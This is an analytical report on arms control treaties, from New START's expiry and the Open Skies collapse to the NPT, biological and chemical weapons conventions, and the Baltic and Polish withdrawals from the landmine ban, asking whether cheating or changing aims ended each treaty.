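Russia completed its withdrawal from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 7 November 2023, nearly two years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The same day, the treaty's NATO members announced that they would suspend it for as long as necessary. They did not withdraw, so the treaty still exists in law, but it restrains no important military power. Its ceilings had already become less relevant because most European armies shrank far below them after the Cold War, for budgetary and political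 reasons. The armies' low numbers before 2022 are therefore weak evidence of what the treaty achieved.

### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, which came into force in 2002, requires its members to accept unarmed observation flights over their whole territory at short notice, but sets no limits on weapons. Any member can obtain the images from any flight. This gave small countries without satellites a way to see what their neighbours were doing.

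From 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed Baltic territory, to 500 kilometres. It also refused flights close to the borders of two breakaway regions of Georgia, which it recognised as independent states outside the treaty. The United States first responded in kind, and from 2018 it restricted the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrew permission for overnight stops at two air bases. After Russia refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019, the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the United States left the treaty that November.

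Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass images to the United States and would still allow flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the guarantees it wanted and left in December 2021. Russian officials had a reasonable complaint, since American allies could still photograph Russia while Russia could no longer photograph the United States.

The Open Skies treaty is still in force among its 32 remaining members, but most flights are now between countries that have little to fear from each other. Many European members had used the treaty mainly to watch Russia, and that use ended in 2021.

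### New START before its expiry

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the actual number of warheads could be higher. The treaty also capped deployed and non-deployed launchers at 800 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

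In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to keep to its numerical limits. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), his reason was that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. In both accounts, the suspension arose from the war in Ukraine, which the treaty did not cover.

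Both sides then shared less information but kept the limits in place. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reported that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests. Russia soon clarified that it would still announce launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data and, in June, stopped most of its notifications too. *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* (Madhani, 2023) reported that, at the same time, the Biden administration offered unconditional talks on a future framework.

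The limits themselves seem to have held. The American government concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, as Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* records. It had to judge this without inspections. Thomas Wright, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, calls the treaty after 2023 a "zombie extension". RFE/RL reports his view that the United States should not have kept observing the limits unconditionally. But even if he is right that the treaty existed only in name, both governments apparently kept their arsenals near the agreed size for three years.

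New START expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so extending it again would have required a new agreement. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. His offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* finds no sign that he replied before the deadline. Hours after the treaty expired, he called it "badly negotiated", said that it was being "grossly violated" and asked for a new one. When reporters asked whether the two sides had agreed to keep to the old terms in the meantime, his spokeswoman answered "Not to my knowledge", according to *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (Tandon, 2026).

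### New START's limits since February 2026

Russia first said that it was no longer bound by New START. Six days after the treaty expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still respecting the central limits and would continue to do so only as long as the United States did not exceed them. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, also reports a speech by Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, who made no such commitment. DiNanno said that the United States had spare nuclear capacity that it could use if the president ordered it.

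The American armed forces' known actions have mostly been preparations. In February the air force command responsible for nuclear weapons said it could, if ordered, add warheads to its Minuteman III missiles and make all its B-52 bombers nuclear-capable again. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США готовы установить дополнительные ядерные боеголовки на ракеты Minuteman III* notes that the 400 missiles now have one warhead each, and that 30 of the 76 bombers had been converted to carry only conventional weapons.

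Reports conflict on whether the US navy has put more missiles on its submarines since New START expired. To stay within the treaty, the navy had sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines (The War Zone). Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the navy had begun loading more missiles onto some of them. But eight months later a serving naval officer wrote that 20 tubes per boat "remain operational" after the treaty conversion (Howard (2026), in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*). She may have been using the standard figure rather than reporting on each boat. Reopening tubes would also take time, so a change within days of the expiry is hard to believe. A large American increase therefore looks unproven, and so does strict compliance by either side, now that neither has to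 give the other a count of its weapons.

Each government has some reason to wait. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the US side in the New START negotiations, told the Senate in February that Russia could load extra warheads faster than the United States if Washington started to expand its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes her warning against facing a rapid Russian build-up and China's growing arsenal at the same time. Her argument rests on who would gain from the first year of a race, so it doesn't require trusting Russia.

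Talks on a replacement have barely begun. The Kremlin said in February that negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi had agreed that talks should start quickly. In October the deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, said that Russia had no bilateral dialogue with the United States, only occasional meetings on the margins of international events (Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026)). Putin had said earlier that month that he was ready to return to negotiations, and Moscow said its proposals had gone unanswered.

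The American government wants China included. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Beijing says those two should make deep cuts first. The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador said the country would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage. China takes part in a dialogue among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose experts met in Cairo in December 2025, but that dialogue has not included negotiations on limits.

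Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised in a joint declaration to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication channel. These might lower the risk of misunderstanding, but they would leave all three arsenals without a legal limit.

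### Cheating or a change of aims?

Years can pass between a breach and the end of a treaty. The table shows the time from when the breach began or became publicly known to when the treaty ended between the main rivals.

| Treaty | Main breach | End between the main rivals | Gap | The collapse followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | None that led to the exit | 1936 | n/a | A change of aims |
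| ABM | Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 | 2002 | 19 years | A change of aims |
| INF | 9M729 missile, 2014 | 2019 | 5 years | Both |
| CFE | Russian suspension, 2007 | 2023 | 16 years | Both, with the change of aims first |
| Open Skies | Limits over Kaliningrad, 2014 | 2020–21 | 6–7 years | Both |
| New START | Russian suspension, 2023 | 2026 | 3 years | Both, at a fixed expiry date |

None of the six treaties ended because of cheating alone. The INF Treaty comes closest, since Russia's missile violated its central ban and Russia would not give the missile up. But one American administration knew of the breach and stayed in the treaty, and the next, which also wanted missiles to match China's, left. The breach provided the legal ground and much of the allied support for leaving. It is hard to say whether the United States would have left without it.

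The change of aims is clearest in the two cases where the departing state did not cite a breach as its reason for leaving. Japan wanted a bigger navy than the ratio allowed, and the United States wanted a missile defence. Russia wanted to escape the CFE Treaty's limits, which were designed for a Cold War balance that had since moved against it, and it openly broke the treaty before leaving. NATO eventually suspended the treaty in response to Russia's conduct. The United States left Open Skies partly because Russia had violated it and partly because the administration saw little use in a treaty whose images it could mostly get from satellites. Russia then left, largely in reaction to the American exit.

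New START is the hardest case to classify because neither party terminated it. Russia's refusal to allow inspections gave the United States a reason to distrust an informal extension, but the American demand to include China would have been an obstacle even if Russia had complied fully.

Reciprocity still shaped what the parties did in between. The United States responded to flight limits by imposing its own, and to missing data by withholding its own. Lavrov openly made Russian restraint after February 2026 conditional on American restraint. These responses were narrower and slower than the simple model of permanent punishment predicts. They fit better with a model in which the injured party retaliates in proportion and keeps the rest of the bargain while it is still worth having.

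## Why did the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties survive serious violations?

The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have survived worse violations than the Krasnoyarsk radar. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and tested nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the ban on biological weapons and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and kept gassing its own citizens. All three treaties are still in force, and nearly every state belongs to each of them.

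A humanitarian purpose can't be the whole reason these treaties survived, since the NPT is a security treaty and the other two have both security and humanitarian purposes. The treaties' large membership explains why they kept their legal force, but not why the members most exposed to each violation stayed in and, as far as anyone can tell, mostly kept their promises. Many of those members had some other protection, such as a powerful ally or nuclear weapons of their own.

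### The nuclear bargain

The NPT took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology. Argentina described the arrangement as "the disarmament of the disarmed" (Arms Control Association, *The NPT at 50*).

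Members without nuclear weapons therefore forgo them partly because their neighbours do the same, and partly in exchange for the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. American and Russian arsenals shrank greatly after the Cold War, but the treaty sets no timetable for disarmament and all five nuclear powers are now modernising their forces. A former EU ambassador to the IAEA writes in an analysis for the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences that many other members see this as a breach of the treaty's spirit. Restraint between neighbours seems to matter more than the promise to disarm, because if members stayed in the NPT mainly for that promise, they should have been leaving for decades. A new nuclear state would directly upset that restraint.

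### Iraq's secret programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. Under a basic inspection agreement, inspectors check the nuclear materials and sites that a state declares. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site. UN teams with much wider powers uncovered the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. That war was fought over Kuwait, so the treaty's own inspections played no part in the discovery.

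Other members responded by strengthening the inspections. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and faster access, including to places a state hasn't declared. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, writes that 140 states have accepted it. He adds that a patient cheat could still get very close to a weapon, because the NPT allows its members to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes.

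Punishing Iraq proved harder than improving the rules. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four violations, including Iraq's defiance of the disarmament terms that the UN Security Council imposed after the 1991 Gulf War. Within a few years, several council members wanted to resume normal trade with Iraq. Only the invasion of 2003, which did enormous harm, settled whether Iraq still had banned weapons.

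### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that their samples didn't match its account of how much plutonium it had made. When the IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

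That deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT and that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The other members have never formally agreed on whether the exit was valid, so some counts list 191 members and others 190.

Under the theory of reciprocity, a neighbour's bomb should lead others to want one. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reason to build one and the technical ability to do it, but both stayed in the NPT. Both had American promises of protection and American troops on their territory. South Korea's history suggests that the protection mattered. The country began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two divisions from there, and ratified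 the treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure.

Two years after North Korea's first notice of withdrawal, the members agreed without a vote to make the NPT permanent. *A subtle call to greatness*, an article on that decision, attributes it to American power. With the Soviet Union gone, states that didn't want to commit themselves could no longer play one superpower off against the other, and the United States could entrench a system that many of them thought unjust.

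President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. Robichaud names three causes that reinforce one another: alliance guarantees, controls on exports of nuclear equipment, and the threat of sanctions or force. He thinks a fourth, the general belief that respectable states don't seek the bomb, may matter more than any of them. The causes are hard to separate because the states that share the belief most strongly are often those an ally already protects.

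### Does membership itself reduce weapons programmes?

A simple comparison of members with non-members would exaggerate the NPT's effect. States that have no interest in a bomb lose nothing by joining, while India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to keep the option and stayed out. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used each state's record on other agreements open to all states to estimate how ready it was to join treaties in general. They then adjusted for the chance that it would have ratified the NPT anyway. After the adjustment, members were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

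The study's weak point is that it infers a government's attitude to the NPT from its record on treaties in general. A government may readily sign trade and environmental agreements and still want a bomb, and its record on those agreements wouldn't reveal that. Few states have ever run weapons programmes, so a handful of cases can change the result. Fuhrmann and Lupu also summarised 13 earlier statistical studies. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that six of these found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no clear relationship. The article examines whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all.

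CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* argues that no country has made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea comes close to being an exception, because American intelligence agencies believed in the 1990s that it already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. So the NPT probably reduces the number of weapons programmes, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much.

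### Iran and the failed conference of 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and has always said that its nuclear programme is peaceful, though the IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had done coordinated work on a weapon before the end of 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, and the agency's director general said in September 2026 that inspectors had not carried out checks on the ground for more than six months. According to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán acelera un proyecto en el Parlamento* (2026), he also said that the agency had lost track of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the level used in weapons.

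That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info. Iranian members of parliament submitted a bill to leave the NPT, and 130 of them signed a statement supporting withdrawal. They described the treaty as a "reciprocal balance" in which members give up the bomb and receive rights and security in return (Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). They also claimed that inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose targets.

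Their complaint, like the American one about Russia's missile, is about reciprocity. But they argue that membership failed to protect Iran from attack by the United States, which belongs to the treaty, and Israel, which doesn't. They don't accuse another member of secretly building a bomb. Some of this may be bargaining. Iran had earlier threatened to leave in the hope of stopping European governments from restoring UN sanctions, but didn't leave when they did so.

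In late November the chairman of the Iranian parliament's security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty if the leadership decided to do so, Kommersant reported. The foreign ministry's spokesman said Iran had not decided to leave and would observe its obligations while it remained a member. He acknowledged a debate about whether to stay, according to the Russian magazine Profile, which adds that the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, makes the final decision.

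The dispute also dominated the NPT's Review Conference, where members assess the treaty every five years. The conference closed in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. The United States insisted on keeping a statement in the final draft that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran objected that the text singled it out and ignored the attacks on its facilities. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, a comment from the Berlin research institute SWP, judges that the conflict with Iran divided the conference even more than Russia's war in Ukraine did.

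Another problem, besides the wording on Iran, was that successive drafts had already weakened or dropped passages on nuclear sharing between allies, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs. Still, a failed conference doesn't release anyone from the treaty. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, writes that no member has defected since North Korea. He must mean that none has withdrawn, because Syria secretly built a reactor after 2003. He sees a greater danger that the treaty will become irrelevant while remaining in force.

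### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, making or keeping biological weapons. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it set up no inspectorate. The United States had less reason to insist on checking compliance because President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, after his administration concluded that they had little military use.

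The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the treaty. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a breach, but couldn't prove it.

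Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed, banned further work and said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites. The visits to civilian laboratories went ahead, but Russia never opened its main military ones, and the process lapsed within a few years. The American government has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

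The Soviet breach is a harder test than Iraq's, because the Soviet weapons threatened countries that could easily have restarted their own programmes. As far as anyone has shown, the United States and Britain did not. They could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so matching the Soviet arsenal would have gained them little. It also helped that the proof arrived only as the Cold War was ending, when Russia, the Soviet Union's successor, was asking for their help.

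Suspicion seems to have done some of the damage on the Soviet side that the model in the previous sections predicts. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He stopped believing this after touring American sites in 1991. Inspections in the 1970s might not have found the Soviet laboratories, but they could have removed one excuse for them.

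### Verification talks since 2001

In the 1990s members of the BWC began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits, and would have allowed investigations when a member suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. The argument has some force, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. But the rejection ended the talks, and nothing replaced the protocol.

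The members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group on ways to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's penultimate meeting, in Geneva in August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. The group decides by consensus, so any one member can block the result.

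NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies disagreement over exports as another obstacle. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse a sale. The working group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before it reports to a Review Conference in 2027. Even if states agreed on everything, inspections wouldn't start soon, because much of the verification text concerns what a further working group would discuss.

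### Has a treaty that can't detect cheating survived?

The BWC has 189 members and no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Arguably, it has survived in name only. The Soviet Union may even have gained from it, because its secret weapons were more valuable once a rival had disarmed. If hardly any state wants biological weapons, an unenforceable ban could last indefinitely without changing what any state does.

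Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, defends the Biological Weapons Convention by arguing that it deserves a major part of the credit for biological weapons never becoming as widespread as many people had feared. Koch and colleagues also think the convention is worth having, as a statement of international norms, though they expect states to violate it. Secrecy also constrains the violator. The Soviet Union could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and it had to hide the work from its own scientists' foreign colleagues.

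The ban has therefore survived as a rule that governments feel obliged to deny breaking. That is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that other states are disarmed, and no one can say how well members comply today. The case for the convention also depends on biological weapons remaining unattractive. At the August meeting, the chairman pointed to reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses unknown in nature. If such work made biological weapons easier to control and aim, members would have a stronger reason to want them, and the convention as it stands couldn't reassure them that their rivals were complying.

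### Poison gas and the promise not to go first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas, but France, Britain, the Soviet Union and many others joined with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. Under these reservations, a state was typically bound only towards other parties, and was no longer bound if an enemy or its allies used gas. In practice the ban became a promise not to use gas first, and the big armies kept large stocks to retaliate with.

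Armies in Europe had ample gas in the Second World War but did not use it against one another in battle. Fear of retaliation is a plausible reason, though many officers also thought gas a clumsy weapon. Britain prepared to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on its beaches in 1940, which would have been first use. Countries that couldn't retaliate with gas had less protection. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.

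Iraq followed the same pattern. It was a party to the Geneva Protocol but used chemical weapons against Iran from 1983 and against its own Kurdish population at Halabja in 1988, according to a Hoover Institution essay. UN investigators confirmed attacks on Iranian troops in 1984. The Security Council criticised Iraq but imposed no sanctions for the attacks, and several governments, including the United States, preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

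Iran had no ally willing to stop Iraq's chemical attacks and no gas of its own to deter them. In 1998 it acknowledged developing a chemical weapons capability in the last phase of the Iran-Iraq War, and said it had ended the effort after the ceasefire. Investigators have found no firm proof that it used such weapons. Iranian leaders cite religious objections to their use, but the program's late start may have mattered as much. The Geneva Protocol remained in force throughout the war, so a treaty's legal force alone is weak evidence that its ban is working.

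### Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed the gaps Iraq had exploited. It bans possession as well as use, allows no reservations to its articles and requires members to destroy their stocks under inspection by the OPCW. In 1991 the United States had agreed to give up even the right to retaliate with gas once the convention took effect. American and Soviet stocks were ageing and expensive to guard, and both governments had more useful weapons. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

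Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks after it joined. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. In April 2021 the convention's members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to any member.

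The suspension didn't bring Syria back into compliance, which became possible only when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. OPCW inspectors have visited repeatedly since February 2025 and now have a permanent presence there. Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports that about 100 more may have gone undeclared. In March 2026 the new government presented a US-backed plan to find and destroy what remained.

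On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026)). The decision had 67 co-sponsors and passed by consensus, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria's rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*. Because members had not abandoned the treaty, Syria's obligations and the inspectors' powers were still in place when a government willing to cooperate took over.

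Syria is a weaker test of reciprocity than it appears, because its victims were mostly Syrian civilians and rebels, so the attacks didn't leave any other member at a military disadvantage. The accusations against Russia are more dangerous for the treaty. Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian troops of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies both accusations. It failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023, but the other members haven't suspended its rights or left the treaty.

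### What the threatened members had instead

The scores below are judgements. "High" membership means that nearly all states belong, though some of the missing ones matter a great deal.

| Treaty | Legal force | Membership | Compliance | Main protection of the members most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | High | High, with one withdrawal; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined | Good among most members without nuclear weapons; poor in Iraq and North Korea | American alliances |
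| BWC | High | High | Very poor in the Soviet Union; unknown today | Nuclear weapons |
| Geneva Protocol | High | High | Good between armies with gas; poor against those without it | Their own gas |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | High, without Israel, Egypt and North Korea | Good on destroying declared stocks; poor in Syria | Conventional forces and allies |

Legal force is the same in every row of the table, so it can't explain much. Protection explains more. South Korea, Japan, the United States and Britain could all stay within a treaty after a dangerous violation because they had another way to deter the violator, either an ally or a nuclear arsenal. In the earlier model, this raises S, the payoff for complying while a rival is armed. The banned weapon then adds little protection, so even a modest stigma is enough to keep a state from wanting it.

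Iran in the 1980s is the clearest case of a threatened party without such protection, and it began to build chemical weapons, which Iraq was using against it. Today Iran again has no ally committed to its defence, and it faces two nuclear-armed enemies. If it left the NPT and built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would be the next member to watch. Its crown prince said in 2018 that his country would follow suit if Iran developed a bomb. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, but neither government has clearly said whether it covers a nuclear threat.

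## What happened to the landmine and cluster munition bans when war came close?

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They were the first states to leave it, and they did so even though they had protection as members of NATO. Similar protection from a powerful ally had helped keep Japan and South Korea in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after North Korea left. Ukraine, which Russia had invaded in 2022, remained a member of the Mine Ban Treaty but declared that it would stop applying the ban until the war ended.

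All six governments cited the danger from Russia, which never joined the treaty, so none of them was reacting to a breach by another member. According to the common explanation, humanitarian treaties should hold after such a breach. Thailand's 2025 accusation against Cambodia is closer to that situation, because both countries belong to the ban.

### Two bans negotiated without a veto

Austria drafted the landmine treaty, and governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997. In June, 154 countries met in Brussels. By the last day, 97 governments had signed a declaration calling for negotiations in Oslo based on the Austrian text, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. A government had to endorse the declaration to take full part in Oslo, so most opponents of a total ban were absent. About 90 countries accepted the final text on 18 September, as the Arms Control Association's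 *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reported at the time. The United States stayed out, arguing that it still needed mines in Korea.

Governments had also met in Bonn that April to discuss verification, but the treaty they agreed on has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask it for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to reply. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can meet and vote to send up to nine experts to investigate. Campaigners do most of the routine checking. Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines has published an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*, based on public information and a network of researchers.

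The ban on cluster munitions was negotiated the same way. Israel scattered large numbers of them over southern Lebanon in 2006, and many failed to explode and kept killing people after the ceasefire. When a UN conference that worked by consensus declined to negotiate a ban that November, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Campaigners and survivors attended the later meetings alongside diplomats, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008.

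The United States, Russia and China took no part in the Dublin decision, but America's allies did, and they won two concessions. The treaty's definition of cluster munitions excludes some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can find a single target and disarm itself. Article 21 also lets members fight alongside states that still use cluster munitions. These compromises made it easier for NATO countries to join. Members have since destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions, and nobody has documented any use by a member. But several of the countries most worried about Russia, including Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, never joined.

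### What the mine ban achieved

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), 157 of the 162 current members report having no stockpile, and 32 have cleared all the mined land they knew of, most recently Oman in 2025 and Croatia in March 2026. Destroying stockpiles is probably the treaty's clearest success, because a government that has destroyed its mines needs time and money to replace them.

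Clearance has been much slower. The treaty gives each member ten years to clear its land but allows extensions. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) records that 26 of the 32 members with deadlines still ahead of them in 2025 had been clearing their land for at least 20 years. Members said they had released about 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, but 80% of this came from surveys that found no evidence of mines on land previously marked as suspect. Actual clearance covers far less ground. The demining charity MAG reports that 163 square kilometres were cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025 (*2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2026).

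The Brazilian news site iG reports about 25,000 casualties in 1999 and 3,300 in 2013. The earlier number was a rough estimate, while *Landmine Monitor* counts only casualties its researchers can document, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. Casualties would have fallen somewhat even without a treaty, because wars in heavily mined countries such as Angola ended. Still, most of the world's armies gave up a weapon they had used for decades, and many states that didn't join stopped exporting it.

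### Breaches before 2022

Several members broke the Mine Ban Treaty before the war in Ukraine. Turkey, Greece and Belarus missed their 1 March 2008 deadline for destroying their stockpiles. Turkey finished in 2011, and Belarus in 2017 with money from the European Union. Greece still has mines, largely because of problems with the company it hired to destroy them. Ukraine missed its deadline of 1 June 2010 and had more than three million mines left when Russia invaded.

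The most serious case was in Yemen, where government troops laid mines north-east of the capital during the uprising of 2011. Two years later a new government admitted the violation. The other members asked it to investigate and report back but imposed no penalty.

This mild treatment kept every violator in the treaty and got two of the four overdue stockpiles destroyed. No member responded to a breach by rearming. The best evidence for the humanitarian theory is that Turkey destroyed nearly three million mines while Greece, an old rival, still had a large stockpile. But both countries belong to NATO and have many other weapons, and Yemen's mines didn't threaten another member either. These cases show only that members tolerate violations that don't endanger them, which is the easy part of what the theory predicts.

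### Why five countries left

Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022, some of them made as recently as 2021. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines considers this the most widespread use of such mines in decades.

In March 2025 Lithuania withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, becoming the first of Russia's neighbours to leave a humanitarian treaty and the only state ever to leave this one. It had reported owning no cluster munitions, but said it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools", as quoted by the political scientist Benjamin Duerr. Russia and Ukraine were already using cluster munitions in their war, and the United States had been supplying them to the Ukrainian army since 2023, but none of the three belonged to the convention.

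On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban as well. They wrote that the threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later, Finland's prime minister announced that his country would follow. He said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing security environment. The table gives the date each withdrawal took effect.

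| Country | Left on | Stated reasons | Mines since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | Freedom of choice for its forces; solidarity with its neighbours | No announced plan to make or buy them |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | Freedom of choice for its forces | Reportedly wants to buy them with EU funds |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Freedom of choice for its forces | In talks with Poland and Ukraine on production |
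| Finland | 10 January 2026 | A changing security environment | Plans to start producing one million in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Equality with Russia; lessons from Ukraine | Ordering almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers |

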